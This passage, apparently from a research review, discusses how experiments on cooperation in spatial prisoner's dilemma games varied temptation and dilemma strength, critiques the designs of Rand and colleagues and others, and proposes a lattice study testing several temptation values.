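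### One payoff matrix at a time

Apart from Rand and colleagues, all these researchers used a single payoff matrix, so each study measured cooperation at only one level of temptation. Combining their results does not give a reliable curve of cooperation against temptation. For example, Traulsen and colleagues (r = 0.5) and Grujić and Lenaerts (r = 0.25) both used 4 by 4 lattices with four neighbours per player. Cooperation started at 70% in the harder game and 50% in the easier one, but the participants, stakes and number of rounds also differed.

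Rand and colleagues tested three benefit-to-cost ratios, which correspond to dilemma strengths (r) of 1, 1/3 and 0.2. But changing r alters both T and S relative to R, so the effect of temptation alone remains unknown. The rings are also a poor substitute for a lattice, because when each person has two neighbours, a cluster of cooperators touches defectors only at its two ends, however large it grows.

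Temptation may affect people even though moody conditional cooperation depends on actions and not payoffs, because participants knew the payoffs and may have adjusted their behaviour to them. In Rand and colleagues' experiments, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 14.1% of the time when B/c was no greater than k, compared with 5.1% when it was greater. A simulation that raises T but keeps a rule measured at b = 1.43 would leave out this kind of adjustment.

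Separate groups could play on the same four-neighbour lattice with R = 7 and P = S = 0 but different values of T. Rand and colleagues' condition predicts that keeping neighbours fixed stops helping cooperation once T passes about 11.7. Language models would make it easy to test many more values, but researchers would need human results at those values to tell whether the models respond to temptation as people do.
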